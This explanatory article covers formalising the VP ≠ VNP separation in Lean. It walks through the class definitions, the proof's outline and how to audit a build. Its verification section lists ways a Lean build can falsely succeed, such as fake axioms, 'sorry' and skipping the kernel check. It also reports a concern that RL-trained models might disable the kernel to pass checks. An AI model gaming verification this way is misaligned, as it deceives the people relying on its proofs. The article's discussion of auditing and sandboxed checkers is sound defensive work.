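A `PolyFamily` gives, for each n, a number of variables and a polynomial in that many variables. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) is looser about the number of variables. It defines VP for families in which fₙ has exactly n variables, but then defines VNP using a VP family in which gₙ has n + m variables. A reader can adjust for this mismatch, but Lean would reject it. Keeping the number of variables in a separate function avoids the problem and also allows the n×n permanent, which has n² variables, to be member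 n of its family.

`PolyBounded` means that the same number k works for every n. The added k is needed for small n. Without it, the bound at n = 1 would be 1ᵏ = 1, and a family whose member at n = 1 has two variables could not be in VP.

`InVP` has three conditions. The first two bound the number of variables and the degree. The third requires a polynomially bounded function s such that, for every n, some circuit of size at most s(n) computes fₙ. Because "for every n" comes before "some circuit", the circuits for different n can be unrelated.

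`fill e` uses Mathlib's `bind₁` to replace the last m variables with the zeros and ones in e, leaving the first v unchanged. `InVNP` requires a VP family gₙ with m(n) extra variables such that fₙ is the sum of gₙ over all 2^m(n) ways of setting the extra variables to 0 or 1. `InVNP` does not need separate bounds on fₙ's variables or degree, because the bound on gₙ's variables covers both the original and the extra ones, and neither substituting numbers nor adding the results can raise the degree.

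### The final theorem

With these definitions, the theorem itself takes two lines.

```lean
theorem vp_ne_vnp (K : Type) [Field K] :
    ∃ f : PolyFamily K, InVNP f ∧ ¬ InVP f := by
  sorry
```

In this illustration, `sorry` replaces the proof. The theorem means that for any field K, some family over K is in VNP but not in VP. Both classes depend on the field, which *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) writes as a subscript. Since K comes before f in the statement, the proof can use different families for different fields, such as the permanent where it works and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial elsewhere.

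The only algebraic assumption about K is `[Field K]`, so the theorem covers fields of characteristic 2. Excluding them would require a further hypothesis, such as `(2 : K) ≠ 0`. Declaring K as a `Type` also restricts the theorem slightly. Lean arranges types in levels to avoid paradoxes, and `Type` is the lowest level that contains ordinary mathematical objects, including the rational, real and complex numbers and all the finite fields. Writing `Type u` in the theorem and the definitions, where u can be any level, would cover fields at every level.

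The family f has bounded degree and a bounded number of variables because it is in VNP. It can therefore fail to be in VP only because its circuits are too large, meaning that for every k there is some n at which every circuit for fₙ has more than nᵏ + k gates. This condition still allows small circuits at most values of n, but the explicit bound in Anthropic's paper rules them out for all sufficiently large matrices. Wesonga's Lean theorem also covers all large n. For every depth and every bound c·nᵏ, there is an N such that no circuit of that depth within the bound computes parity for any n above N.

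The paper's explicit bound also needs care in Lean because its exponent contains (log m)^(1/3). Lean would normally treat the `1/3` in `(Real.logb 2 m) ^ (1/3)` as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The cube root would then become 1 and the bound would become m^c. For c = 1, that bound already follows from counting variables, since m² − 1 > m for every m ≥ 2. Writing the exponent as `(1/3 : ℝ)` avoids this by making it a real number.

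### Slips that change the theorem

The wrong definitions below would all compile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

If VP were defined with trees instead of circuits, the theorem would still be true, but weaker. *P versus NP and geometry* calls the tree version of the class VPₑ. It is contained in VP, because a tree is a circuit that never reuses a result, so a family outside VPₑ could still be in VP. VNP would stay the same, since Valiant showed that small formulas are enough for gₙ. The mistake would be easy to make, both because trees are natural in Lean and because, according to Bürgisser, one of Valiant's 1979 papers used formulas as its model of computation.

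Lower bounds for trees are also easier to prove. In a collection of ten proofs, OpenAI gives a lower bound of order n²·log log n gates for circuits that compute the n×n permanent, and n⁴/log n leaves for formulas. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* proves the same formula bound for fields of characteristic zero, such as the rational numbers. The proof takes a block of about log n matrix entries and treats the permanent as a polynomial in those entries alone, with coefficients that depend on the rest of the matrix. Roughly n² of these coefficients are independent, meaning that no polynomial equation connects them, so the formula must have at least about n² leaves with entries from the block. The matrix divides into about n²/log n blocks, and different blocks have separate leaves in a tree, so the counts add up to n⁴/log n. The argument gives no such bound on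 the number of gates in a circuit, because a circuit can use one intermediate result many times.

Claude's lower bound for the permanent is larger than any polynomial, but if Claude had proved it only for trees, the permanent could still have been in VP. Fortnow notes that any VP circuit can be rebuilt with a depth of order (log n)². Each additional level at most doubles the size of the corresponding tree, so every VP family has trees of size at most 2^(C·(log n)²) for some constant C. Anthropic gives the bound for the permanent as 2^(c·(log m)^(4/3)), which is smaller than this for large m.

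Losing the degree bound is another possible slip. For trees, a separate bound is unnecessary, because a tree with s gates has degree at most s + 1. Someone who starts from that definition and then allows reuse ends up with a VP that contains x^(2ⁿ), which takes only n gates. If VNP still has its degree bound, x^(2ⁿ) is not in VNP, and the two classes differ for a reason that has nothing to do with the permanent. A theorem that compares the classes as sets would then be trivially true:

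```lean
{f : PolyFamily K | InVP f} ≠ {f | InVNP f}
```

With the correct definitions, this statement is equivalent to the earlier one, because every VP family is in VNP. With the faulty VP, only the earlier statement is still the intended theorem. It requires a family in VNP that is outside VP. Every family in VNP has bounded degree, which rules out x^(2ⁿ), so removing the degree bound from VP doesn't change which VNP families are outside VP.

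The earlier version does not protect against a missing bound on the number of variables. Let fₙ be x₁, treated as a polynomial in 2ⁿ variables. It has degree 1 and a circuit with no gates. If VP limits the number of variables and VNP doesn't, this family is in VNP but not in VP, so both versions of the theorem are trivially true. Defining VNP through `InVP`, as in the code above, prevents both mismatches, because any change to the bounds in VP then also applies to gₙ.

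If VNP allowed unlimited extra variables, the effect would depend on how the size of gₙ is measured. If its circuit must have size polynomial in n, the extra variables add no power, because a circuit with s gates can use at most s + 1 of them and each unused one only doubles the sum. But if the size and degree of gₙ only have to be polynomial in the number of its own variables, then with 4ⁿ extra variables gₙ can be large enough to write out any polynomial of degree n in n variables term by term. VNP would then contain polynomials with exponentially many arbitrary coefficients. Small circuits have too few gates and constants to compute all of these polynomials, so a simple counting argument would prove VP ≠ VNP.

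Some mistakes in the definitions would be harmless because they would make the theorem false. If `PolyBounded` had `∀ n, ∃ k` instead of `∃ k, ∀ n`, each n could have its own k, and every function would be polynomially bounded. Every family would then be in both classes, so VP would equal VNP, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof that they differ.

### Why these classes suit Lean better than Turing-machine classes

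The length of a list of gates is much easier to work with in Lean than the number of steps a Turing machine takes. Meiburg chose to formalize circuit complexity because Turing machines and their classes are "such a pain".

Fortnow's example on Computational Complexity, the proof about randomized algorithms, modifies the inputs of its test by bitwise parity, or XOR. XOR combines two binary strings by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. For example, the XOR of 101 (5) and 011 (3) is 110 (6).

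Cobham's characterization is one way to define polynomial time without Turing machines. It starts with basic functions on the natural numbers: the constant 0, functions that return one of their inputs, 2x and 2x + 1 (which append a 0 or a 1 to the binary form of x), and the "smash" function x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|), where |x| is the number of binary digits of x. New functions are built by composing existing ones, or by recursion on the binary digits of one input if a function already in the class bounds the result of the recursion. Cobham's theorem states that this produces exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

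XOR doesn't fit this pattern well, because it needs the digits of two inputs at once, while the recursion takes digits from only one. Fortnow's solution takes several steps:

- Four recursions define functions that return the last digit of a number, remove the last digit, remove several digits, and choose between two values depending on a digit. Each one needs its own bound.
- Compositions of these give the XOR of two single digits and a function that appends a digit to a number.
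- A further recursion runs through the digits of a long counter T. At each step, it finds the matching digits of x and y by shifting, and appends their XOR to the answer.
- The smash of 2x + 1 and 2y + 1 supplies a T that is long enough.

For 5 and 3, T is the smash of 11 and 7. These have four and three binary digits, so T is 2¹², which has 13. The recursion takes 13 steps. The first ten produce leading zeros, and the last three produce 110. This shows only that XOR takes polynomial time. The proof still has to cover the repeated runs of the test and the OR that combines their answers, and Fortnow points to Toda's theorem as a case where the work would be far worse.

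An algebraic circuit over the two-element field computes the XOR of two bits with one addition gate. The XOR of two n-bit strings takes n gates, and counting them proves this bound. Applying another circuit to the result requires joining the two circuits' lists of gates and renumbering the gates.

A Lean proof must still include details that a paper would skip. The probabilistic part of Fortnow's example uses the inequality nᵏ/2ⁿ < 1, which is false for some small n, so short inputs need a separate argument. Proofs about circuits must also handle small cases, as the added k in `PolyBounded` shows.

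Earlier projects support Fortnow's view of machines. Senellart and Gnatenko report that Forster and colleagues tried to build a framework for Turing machines in Rocq, another proof assistant, and concluded after about 19,000 lines that such machines were "inherently infeasible" as a basis for formal proofs in complexity theory. Senellart and Gnatenko also compared four developments in various proof assistants and found only seven completeness theorems (proofs that a problem is among the hardest in its class) in total.

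Their own Lean library defines complexity classes by the logical formulas that can express the problems in them. NP, for example, consists of the problems expressible by formulas that begin "there exist relations such that". The library contains 73 completeness theorems in 212,000 lines, along with proofs that connect some of the classes to ordinary machines. Formalizing machine-based classes directly may also be getting easier. The OpenAI proof that made Fortnow reconsider shows that L = RL = BPL, which means that randomness does not help programs with very little memory.

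## The argument that the Lean code has to check

Claude's paper derives VP ≠ VNP from a lower bound on circuit size. For some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large m, every circuit for the m×m permanent over a field where 1 + 1 ≠ 0 has more than m^(c·(log m)^(1/3)) gates. The same bound holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field.

### The size of the bound

Write L for log m, with logarithms to base 2, so that the bound is 2^(c·L^(4/3)). It passes m^k once c·L^(1/3) is greater than k, which happens when L exceeds (k/c)³. The theorem promises only that some c works, and the value makes a huge difference. Halving c multiplies the required L by eight:

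| Power to beat | m must exceed, if c = 1 | m must exceed, if c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| m² | 2⁸ = 256 | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8·10¹⁹ |
| m³ | 2²⁷ ≈ 134 million | 2²¹⁶ ≈ 1.1·10⁶⁵ |
| m⁴ | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8·10¹⁹ | 2⁵¹² ≈ 1.3·10¹⁵⁴ |
| m¹⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1·10³⁰¹ | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7·10²⁴⁰⁸ |

For m = 256 and c = 1, the bound is 65,536 gates, one more than the m² − 1 gates that come from counting variables. The old record of about m²·log m comes from results by Strassen in 1973 and by Baur and Strassen in 1983, according to 新智元. With every constant set to 1, the new bound first exceeds the old record at about m = 4,450.

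The best known circuits, from Ryser's formula, have about 2^m gates. At m = 2²⁷ and c = 1, the true size is therefore between 2⁸¹ and roughly 2 to the power of 134 million. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* reports that OpenAI raised the lower bound again a day later. The new bound is still far below 2^m.

### Constants and small cases

On paper, one can write the bound as 2^Ω((log m)^(4/3)), where Ω means "at least some positive constant times this, for all large m". Lean doesn't allow that shorthand, so the formal statement has to write out its meaning in full.

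```lean
-- An illustration, not code from Anthropic's development
import Mathlib

def GrowsFast (size : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∃ M : ℕ, ∀ m ≥ M,
    (m : ℝ) ^ (c * (Real.logb 2 m) ^ (1/3 : ℝ)) < (size m : ℝ)
```

Here `size m` is the number of gates in the smallest circuit for the m×m permanent. The constant c is chosen before m, so the same c has to work for every m from M onwards. If c were chosen after m, one could pick a tiny c for each m, and the statement would imply little more than that the permanent needs at least two gates.

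The phrase "over every field, for some constant c" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that one c works for all fields, or that each field has its own. The Lean statement has to specify which. VP ≠ VNP needs only the weaker version, with a separate c for each field. The base of the logarithm matters less, because switching to natural logarithms changes c only by a factor of about 1.13.

The threshold M is there because the inequality fails for m = 0 and m = 1. The 1×1 permanent is a single variable and needs no gates, but the formula gives 1⁰ = 1. The permanent of an empty matrix is the constant 1, which also needs no gates, but the formula again gives 1 because Mathlib sets the logarithm of 0 to 0.

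If the theorem holds for all large m, it also holds for every m ≥ 2, possibly with a smaller c. When the theorem is known only from some M above 2, c can be reduced, if necessary, until c·(log M)^(1/3) is at most 1. For any m between 2 and M, the bound is then at most m, which is less than m² − 1, and counting variables already shows that at least m² − 1 gates are needed. Mathematicians would rarely write this step down, but a Lean proof of the theorem for every m ≥ 2 has to include it.

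### Cutting a circuit into products

According to Fortnow's outline on the Computational Complexity blog, the proof combines the asymptotic spectrum, rank and diagonalization. It might need all three tools, and considering rank alone helps show why.

Rank applies to matrices, so one first has to turn a polynomial into a matrix. For x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, putting the coefficient of xᵢyⱼ in row i and column j gives the 3×3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. The product of a linear combination of the x's and a linear combination of the y's gives a matrix of rank at most 1, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Writing the polynomial as a sum of such products therefore takes at least three of them.

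With more groups of variables, there are several ways to make the matrix. Let x, y, z and w be four lists of n variables, and take the product of two inner products:

(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)·(z₁w₁ + … + zₙwₙ)

If the rows stand for pairs of an x and a z, and the columns for pairs of a y and a w, the rank is n². If the rows stand for pairs of an x and a y, and the columns for pairs of a z and a w, the rank is 1. The obvious circuit has 4n − 1 gates. For n = 10, it has 39 gates, while the rank in the first arrangement is 100, so a high rank for one division of the groups between rows and columns does not prove that a circuit must be large.

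A small circuit does give low rank, but across divisions that depend on the circuit. Suppose each term of the polynomial takes one variable from each of k groups, and each gate of the circuit involves a fixed set of groups. One can rebuild any circuit for such a polynomial this way, with a growth in size that depends only on k. A walk starts at the output and moves repeatedly to the input that involves more groups. Each step at most halves the number of groups, so the walk reaches a gate that involves more than a third of the k groups and at most two thirds. The circuit's polynomial is then this gate's polynomial times a polynomial in the remaining groups, plus whatever the circuit computes when the gate's value is replaced with 0. Repeating this removes one gate at a time, so a circuit with s gates becomes a sum of at most s products, each split across a balanced division.

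In Lean, "more than a third and at most two thirds" is a condition on whole numbers. For k = 4, it allows only a split with two groups on each side. For k = 1, no number satisfies it, so the walk never reaches a gate that meets the condition, and the lemma needs the hypothesis that k is at least 2. Lean also treats an array with four indices and a matrix indexed by pairs as different objects, so the proof has to convert one to the other when it regroups the coefficients into a matrix. It also has to show that relabelling rows and columns doesn't change the rank.

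The obstacle is that the products in the sum can use different divisions. A product with rank 1 across its own division may have very high rank across another, as the inner products show. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, the polynomials in the recent separations of VP from VNP, including Claude's, require lower bounds that control different divisions at the same time.

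These polynomials are graph state sums. Each edge of a graph gets a label from 1 to q, and each vertex gets a variable indexed by the labels on its edges. The polynomial is the sum, over all labellings, of the product of the vertex variables. For a triangle with q = 2, there are eight labellings, and the sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of three 2×2 matrices. With the same q, the complete graph on four vertices has six edges and therefore 64 labellings. If its vertices are split into two pairs, four edges cross the split and the rank is 2⁴ = 16. If one vertex is separated from the other three, three edges cross and the rank is 2³ = 8.

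### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

Strassen's theory provides measures that behave like rank but need not belong to any one division. It deals with tensors, which are arrays of coefficients with several indices, such as the ones above. Substituting new variables within each group separately can convert one tensor into another. Multiplying two tensors pairs up their indices; for example, the tensor for 2×2 matrix multiplication times the one for 3×3 gives the one for 6×6.

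A spectral point assigns a number to every tensor, subject to these rules:

- a conversion never raises the number;
- the number of a product is the product of the numbers;
- for two tensors with separate variables added together, the numbers add;
- the polynomial x₁y₁z₁ + … + x_q y_q z_q (or its equivalent with more groups) gets the number q.

The rank with one group as rows and all the others as columns is one spectral point, and there are others. If N copies of a tensor U can be converted into N copies of a tensor T, with overhead that becomes negligible as N grows, then no spectral point gives T a larger number than U. By Strassen's duality theorem, the converse also holds, so if the conversion is impossible, some spectral point gives T a larger number than U.

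Matrix multiplication shows how much the other spectral points add. The tensor for 2×2 matrices has rank 4 in all three directions when it is flattened into a matrix, with one group of indices against the other two. The largest value of any spectral point on this tensor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, which follows from the exact exponent of matrix multiplication that OpenAI established in November. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) points out that duality turns this exponent from a minimum over algorithms into a maximum over spectral points. A single spectral point is therefore enough to prove a lower bound.

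The either-or form of duality probably explains the two cases in Claude's proof. If a suitable measure exists, it can serve the same purpose as rank. If none exists, there are conversions that can be used to shorten computations. This would fit Aaronson's description, in which a highly nontrivial "compression" or "shortening" comes before the diagonalization.

The phrases "as N grows" and "negligible overhead" are too imprecise for a proof with explicit bounds. Negligible means that for every δ > 0 the overhead is eventually below 2^(δN), but the theorem does not say from which N, so the limit gives no bound for any particular circuit. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, which has its own proof of VP ≠ VNP, separates the classes using the limit alone but uses a further estimate at finite sizes for its explicit bound. Claude's bound holds for each large m, so its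 Lean proof also has to replace every such limit with an explicit numerical inequality.

### The rank case

Suppose a spectral point is at most p on every balanced product, whichever division the product uses, and equals P on the whole polynomial. Like rank, a spectral point is subadditive, meaning that its value on a sum of tensors is at most the sum of its values on the individual tensors. Writing the polynomial as a sum of balanced products therefore takes at least P/p of them, and a circuit needs about that many gates, apart from the factor that depends on k.

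The state sum for a graph with an edge between every two of its k vertices shows how this leads past every polynomial. It has k·q^(k−1) variables, because each vertex has k − 1 edges. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, the lower bound on circuit size is roughly q raised to the power

√(k·s·(k − s)/2)

for suitable large q, where s is k/3 rounded up. For k = 100, this is about q³³⁵, and there are 100·q⁹⁹ variables, so the circuit size is more than the cube of the number of variables. For k = 10,000, it is more than the 33rd power. In general the power is close to √k/3, which has no upper limit.

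That proof relies on spectral points that OpenAI constructed in papers released the day after Claude's proof. Claude's proof instead has a second case for when the rank argument does not apply.

### The diagonalization case

A small example shows how diagonalization works. Over the two-element field, the polynomials in x and y that need no gates are 1, x, y and 0. We pair them in order with the monomials 1, x, y and xy. The coefficients of these monomials in their paired polynomials are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Swapping zeros and ones gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which are the coefficients of the polynomial xy. This polynomial differs from each one on the list in the coefficient of the paired monomial, so it needs at least one gate. The same method works for circuits with up to s gates, though the list is much longer.

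The recipe fails over the rational numbers because a circuit can use any rational constant. There are therefore infinitely many circuits of each size, but a polynomial has only finitely many coefficients to change. An equation can replace the list. The expression (ax + b)² has two constants and produces three coefficients, p = a², q = 2ab and r = b², which always satisfy q² = 4pr. For x² + 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4, so no choice of a and b gives x² + 1. Similarly, a circuit with s gates has at most 2s constants, so if its output has more than 2s coefficients, they have to satisfy some equation. There are only finitely many ways to wire up s gates, so one can choose coefficients that violate the equations for all of them.

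A paper might deal with finite and infinite fields in one sentence each. In Lean, they require either two separate proofs or one more general proof, and a theorem about every field has to cover both kinds of field. The example shows why, since in characteristic 2 the equation becomes 0 = 0 and x² + 1 equals (x + 1)².

So far this proves only that hard polynomials exist, which a counting argument can also prove. The difficulty is connecting one of them to the permanent. Arguments of this type usually assume that the permanent has small circuits and derive a contradiction. Under that assumption, every VNP family has small circuits too, so a small circuit can replace a sum over exponentially many terms. Repeating this replacement eventually gives a small circuit for a polynomial that diagonalization constructed to have none.

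Each round makes the circuit larger. If one round takes the size from s to s², three rounds take it to s⁸ and ten rounds to s¹⁰²⁴. The size stays polynomial for any fixed number of rounds, but not if the number of rounds grows with m. This is easy to miss on paper, where one can write "polynomial size" after every round. Lean rules out the mistake because the proof has to track the exponent from one round to the next.

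Few people expected diagonalization to help with this problem. In *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, an older post on the permanent, Aaronson wrote that "no one would think of using diagonalization-based techniques" on it. The post was about another obstacle, natural proofs, which Razborov and Rudich described in 1993. Most lower bounds for Boolean circuits rest on a property that is easy to test and that most functions have, but functions with small circuits don't. Such a property for powerful circuits could be used to tell pseudorandom functions from random ones, which modern cryptography assumes nobody can do. Diagonalization builds one particular hard object and needs no property that most functions share. Aaronson now thinks the new proofs should evade the barrier for this reason.

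### Approximating circuits

According to Faisal, the paper's bound also covers approximating circuits. A circuit approximates f if its output is f plus terms that all have a positive power of ε as a factor, so taking the limit means setting ε to 0. This definition makes sense even over the two-element field, which has no notion of distance, and a Lean proof can use it without any mathematical analysis.

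Tracking the coefficient of each power of ε could make an ordinary circuit exponentially larger than the approximating circuit it replaces. A circuit with s gates can involve about 2^s different powers of ε, because each squaring doubles the exponent. Ten squarings, for example, turn ε into ε¹⁰²⁴.

Rank arguments tend to hold in the limit. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when the determinants of all its (r + 1)×(r + 1) submatrices are 0. If such a determinant is 0 for a general ε, it is also 0 at ε = 0. Equations such as q² = 4pr hold in the limit for the same reason. So the rank can't rise in the limit, though it can fall. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + ε) has determinant ε, so its rank falls from 2 to 1 at ε = 0. The number of cubes needed to write a polynomial can rise in the limit, as the earlier example of 3x²y shows, so a lower bound that counted cubes would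 not carry over to the limit.

### From the bound to VP ≠ VNP

The separation takes two more facts: the hard family is in VNP, and no polynomial bound on its circuit size is possible.

For the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, the sum that puts it in VNP can run over tables T of zeros and ones, where T(i,t) = 1 means that the loop visits point i at step t. The two checks from the permanent's sum make sure that each row and column has exactly one mark. The polynomial inside the sum multiplies them by T(1,1) and by the product, over all steps t, of

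Σ T(i,t)·x(i,j)·T(j,t+1), summed over all i and j,

where the step after the last is the first. The factor T(1,1) makes every loop start at point 1. Without it, each loop would appear m times, once for every starting point. In characteristic 2, the whole sum would then be 0 whenever m is even.

For m = 3, two tables are left, and they give the two products of the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. For m = 1, the sum is x(1,1). But Mathlib's definition of a cycle excludes a permutation that moves nothing, so a Hamiltonian cycle polynomial based on it would be 0 at m = 1. The two sides would then differ, and Lean would reject the proof until someone treated m = 1 separately or changed the definition.

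The second fact is a short calculation. Polynomially bounded means at most m^k + k for some fixed k. If m is above the theorem's threshold, at least 2, and large enough for c·(log m)^(1/3) to be at least k + 1, then every circuit has more than m^(k+1) gates. Since m is at least 2, m^(k+1) is at least m^k + m^k, and m^k is at least k, so the circuit has more than m^k + k gates. For c = 1 and k = 3, this argument starts at m = 2⁶⁴, although the bound exceeds m³ as soon as m is above 2²⁷. The larger starting point doesn't matter because the theorem needs only one such m for each k.

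### Permanents as determinants

Suppose that the m×m permanent equals the determinant of an M×M matrix whose entries are affine functions of the permanent's variables. Each entry takes at most about 2m² gates, or 2m²M² for the whole matrix, and the determinant takes about another M⁴. The degree of the determinant is at most M, so M is at least m, and the total is at most about 3M⁴. This is a circuit for the permanent, so the lower bound applies to it. Taking the fourth root gives, up to a constant factor,

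M > m^((c/4)·(log m)^(1/3))

This bound has the same form as the circuit bound, with c/4 in place of c. It is the result Aaronson gives for Valiant's original question.

The previous general lower bound on M was m²/2, according to *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025). By the rule for passing a fixed power, the new bound exceeds m² only when log m > (8/c)³, so for c = 1 the matrix would need more than 2⁵¹² rows, and the old bound is stronger for any matrix that one could write down.

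From above, the best general construction is Grenet's, with M = 2^m − 1. It uses a network with a point for every subset of the columns. An arrow leads from each subset to every subset with one more column, and its weight is the matrix entry for that choice. A path from the empty set to the full set picks a different column for each row, so the paths correspond to the permanent's products. Grenet then merges the empty set with the full set, which turns each path into a loop, and puts a 1 on the diagonal for every other point. All the loops have the same length, so the determinant gives them the same sign. For m = 2, after a change of sign in the first row, the matrix has the rows

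(0, −a, −b), (d, 1, 0), (c, 0, 1)

and its determinant is ad + bc.

The 2×2 permanent can be written as a 2×2 determinant, so Grenet's matrix is larger than necessary for m = 2. It is the smallest possible for m = 3 and m = 4. *The determinantal complexity of the 4*4 permanent is 15* (2026) credits Alper, Bogart and Velasco with proving that the 3×3 permanent needs M = 7, and shows that the 4×4 permanent needs M = 15, where the bound m²/2 gives only 8. Landsberg and Ressayre showed that 2^m − 1 is optimal for matrices that keep a large part of the permanent's symmetry. For larger m, a less symmetric matrix might still be much smaller, though not smaller than Claude's bound allows.

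## What the Lean kernel and the second checker establish

Lean's kernel accepted every proof in Anthropic's Lean code for VP ≠ VNP when the code was compiled, and the 73,000 lines contain no skipped steps, 新智元 reports. The repository then automatically runs a second checker on the result, according to Faisal.

### From source text to a stored theorem

The earlier theorem `perm2_transpose`, about swapping b and c in the 2×2 permanent, can serve to follow a proof through a build. Lean first elaborates the text, which means turning it into an expression with nothing left implicit. It works out, for example, that the `*` in `a * d` is multiplication of natural numbers, and it carries out the two proof instructions. The result is a proof term, an expression whose type should be the theorem's statement. The term Lean builds here is long-winded, but a person could write an equivalent one in a single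 line:

```lean
-- An illustration, not code from Anthropic's development
theorem perm2_transpose' (a b c d : Nat) :
    perm2 a b c d = perm2 a c b d :=
  congrArg (fun t : Nat => a * d + t) (Nat.mul_comm b c)
```

`Nat.mul_comm b c` is a proof that bc = cb. `congrArg` takes a function and a proof that two things are equal, and returns a proof that the function's values on them are equal. The function here adds the product ad to its input.

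The kernel works out the type of this term from the inside out. The inner part has type bc = cb, so the whole term has type ad + bc = ad + cb. The kernel then unfolds `perm2` on both sides of the theorem's statement, gets the same equation, and accepts the term. If the term had used the theorem that b + c = c + b, its type would have been ad + (b + c) = ad + (c + b), which doesn't match the statement, so the kernel would have rejected it.

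After the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean adds its name, statement and proof term to the environment, the collection of everything accepted so far. At the end of the file, Lean writes the new entries to a compiled `.olean` file. Any file that imports this one loads the compiled version, and Lean doesn't send those proofs through the kernel again.

### What a successful build can hide

A build without errors rules out most mistakes in long proofs, such as a lost minus sign or a forgotten small case. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, as Xena points out.

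Still, a build can succeed when something is badly wrong. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files that all compile with the message "Build completed successfully". One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one makes 1 a prime number. Sonny ran three further checks on each file: the list of axioms, `leanchecker`, which rechecks the compiled files with Lean's own kernel, and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

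| File | Axioms listed | `leanchecker` | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proof of 2 + 2 = 4 | none | accepts | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5 declared as an axiom | the new axiom | accepts | refuses |
| 2 + 2 = 5 with `sorry` as its proof | `sorryAx` | accepts | refuses |
| 2 + 2 = 5 with the kernel check turned off | none | rejects | fails |
| 2 + 2 = 5 in a system with only one number | `propext` | accepts | accepts |
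| 2 + 2 = 5 with a plus sign that adds an extra 1 | none | accepts | accepts |
| 1 is prime, by a faulty definition of prime | `propext` | accepts | accepts |

Nanoda rejects the axiom and the `sorry` because Sonny allowed only the three standard axioms. `leanchecker` accepts both, since an axiom is a valid entry in the environment and the proofs that use it are correct.

A single debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, makes Lean store a theorem without checking its proof in the kernel. If the proof is bad, the list of axioms still shows nothing unusual, because the proof isn't an axiom. Only replaying the stored proof through a kernel exposes the problem.

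The last three files pass every check because their theorems are true. In a system with only one number, 2 + 2 = 5 is true. No checker can detect that a reader would understand the statement differently, so a person has to read the definitions.

Rute and Böving (2025) describe other tricks in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat. Lean runs programs while it compiles a file, and such a program can change what a keyword does or add a fake theorem to the environment. Rute worries in particular about subtle hacks in proofs by models trained with reinforcement learning. If a model gets feedback during this training that its proof passed every check except the kernel's, it might disable the kernel. Claude wrote all the Lean code for VP ≠ VNP, so these checks are worth running even for readers who fully trust the people at Anthropic.

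### Looking for `sorry` and listing the axioms

A text search for `sorry` is a quick, reasonable first test, but it also matches the word in comments and in lemmas that the final theorem never uses. It misses gaps in imported libraries and gaps that a program inserts during compilation. Some files also contain `sorry` on purpose, such as when someone writes a statement for others to prove.

`#print axioms` is more reliable because it works on the stored terms. It starts from the theorem's proof, looks at everything the proof uses, then at everything those entries use, and collects the axioms it meets. For a finished theorem that rests on Mathlib, the output usually looks like this, with `finalTheorem` as a placeholder:

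```
'finalTheorem' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are the three standard axioms, which Mathlib uses so freely that a theorem about its polynomials can hardly avoid them. Besides `sorryAx`, the list could contain an axiom that somebody added, which would appear under an unfamiliar name, or one introduced by `native_decide`. This proof instruction runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Böving warns that `native_decide` can still be abused in any checker whose user allows its axiom.

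The list covers one theorem and the lemmas behind it. A clean list for the separation of VP from VNP doesn't cover a bound that the separation doesn't use, so each of the paper's results with a Lean counterpart needs its own audit. Faisal does not give the lists for these theorems, and a successful build alone doesn't reveal them, as Sonny's second and third files show.

`#print axioms` is also part of the software under test. Rute mentions that a bug could make it report no axioms for a theorem that uses some. A separate checker guards against this by rejecting every axiom outside a fixed list.

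### The second checker in the repository

Faisal reports that Anthropic runs the second checker on the VP ≠ VNP proof through continuous integration, a service that runs a fixed set of commands whenever someone changes a repository, usually on a fresh machine. This adds more than a second opinion, because a fresh machine has only the published files and the pinned libraries. The evidence still comes from the publisher, and Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) lists the Lean check as passed on the publisher's word.

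Faisal doesn't name the second checker, and how much it adds depends on which one it is. `leanchecker` would catch a disabled kernel check or a fake theorem, but it uses the same kernel as the build, so a kernel bug could make it accept an invalid proof too. Nanoda would also protect against many kernel bugs, because a different person wrote it in a different language.

How much the second check covers could also vary with the checker and its settings. By default, `leanchecker` replays the files it is given and accepts the libraries they import without rechecking them. With the option `--fresh`, it starts from an empty environment and replays the imports too. Other checkers work from an export, a single file containing only the final theorems and everything they depend on, including the relevant parts of Mathlib.

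Böving, who develops software for Lean at the Lean FRO, the organization behind it, built a checker that treats the code as potentially hostile:

1. It compiles the code in a sandbox, which prevents any program in the code from touching the rest of the computer.
2. A separate process exports the compiled proof.
3. The checker reads the export and refuses any axiom that the user has not allowed.
4. It compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy.
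5. It runs the kernel on the exported proof.

The export runs in a separate process because a compiled file contains memory addresses that Lean follows without checking them. A malicious file could take over the exporter, but not the program that checks the proof. Other kernels can read the same export.

Neither the build nor any second checker examines the paper's prose, its theorems that have no Lean counterpart, or whether the formal statement matches the paper. According to Faisal, only AI readers have judged that match.

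### Repeating the checks

Anyone can repeat the main checks with standard Lean commands, run from the folder that contains the project's lakefile:

```
lake exe cache get         # download Mathlib in compiled form
lake build                 # compile the project and run the kernel
lake env lean Audit.lean   # list the axioms
lake env leanchecker       # send the compiled files through the kernel again
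```

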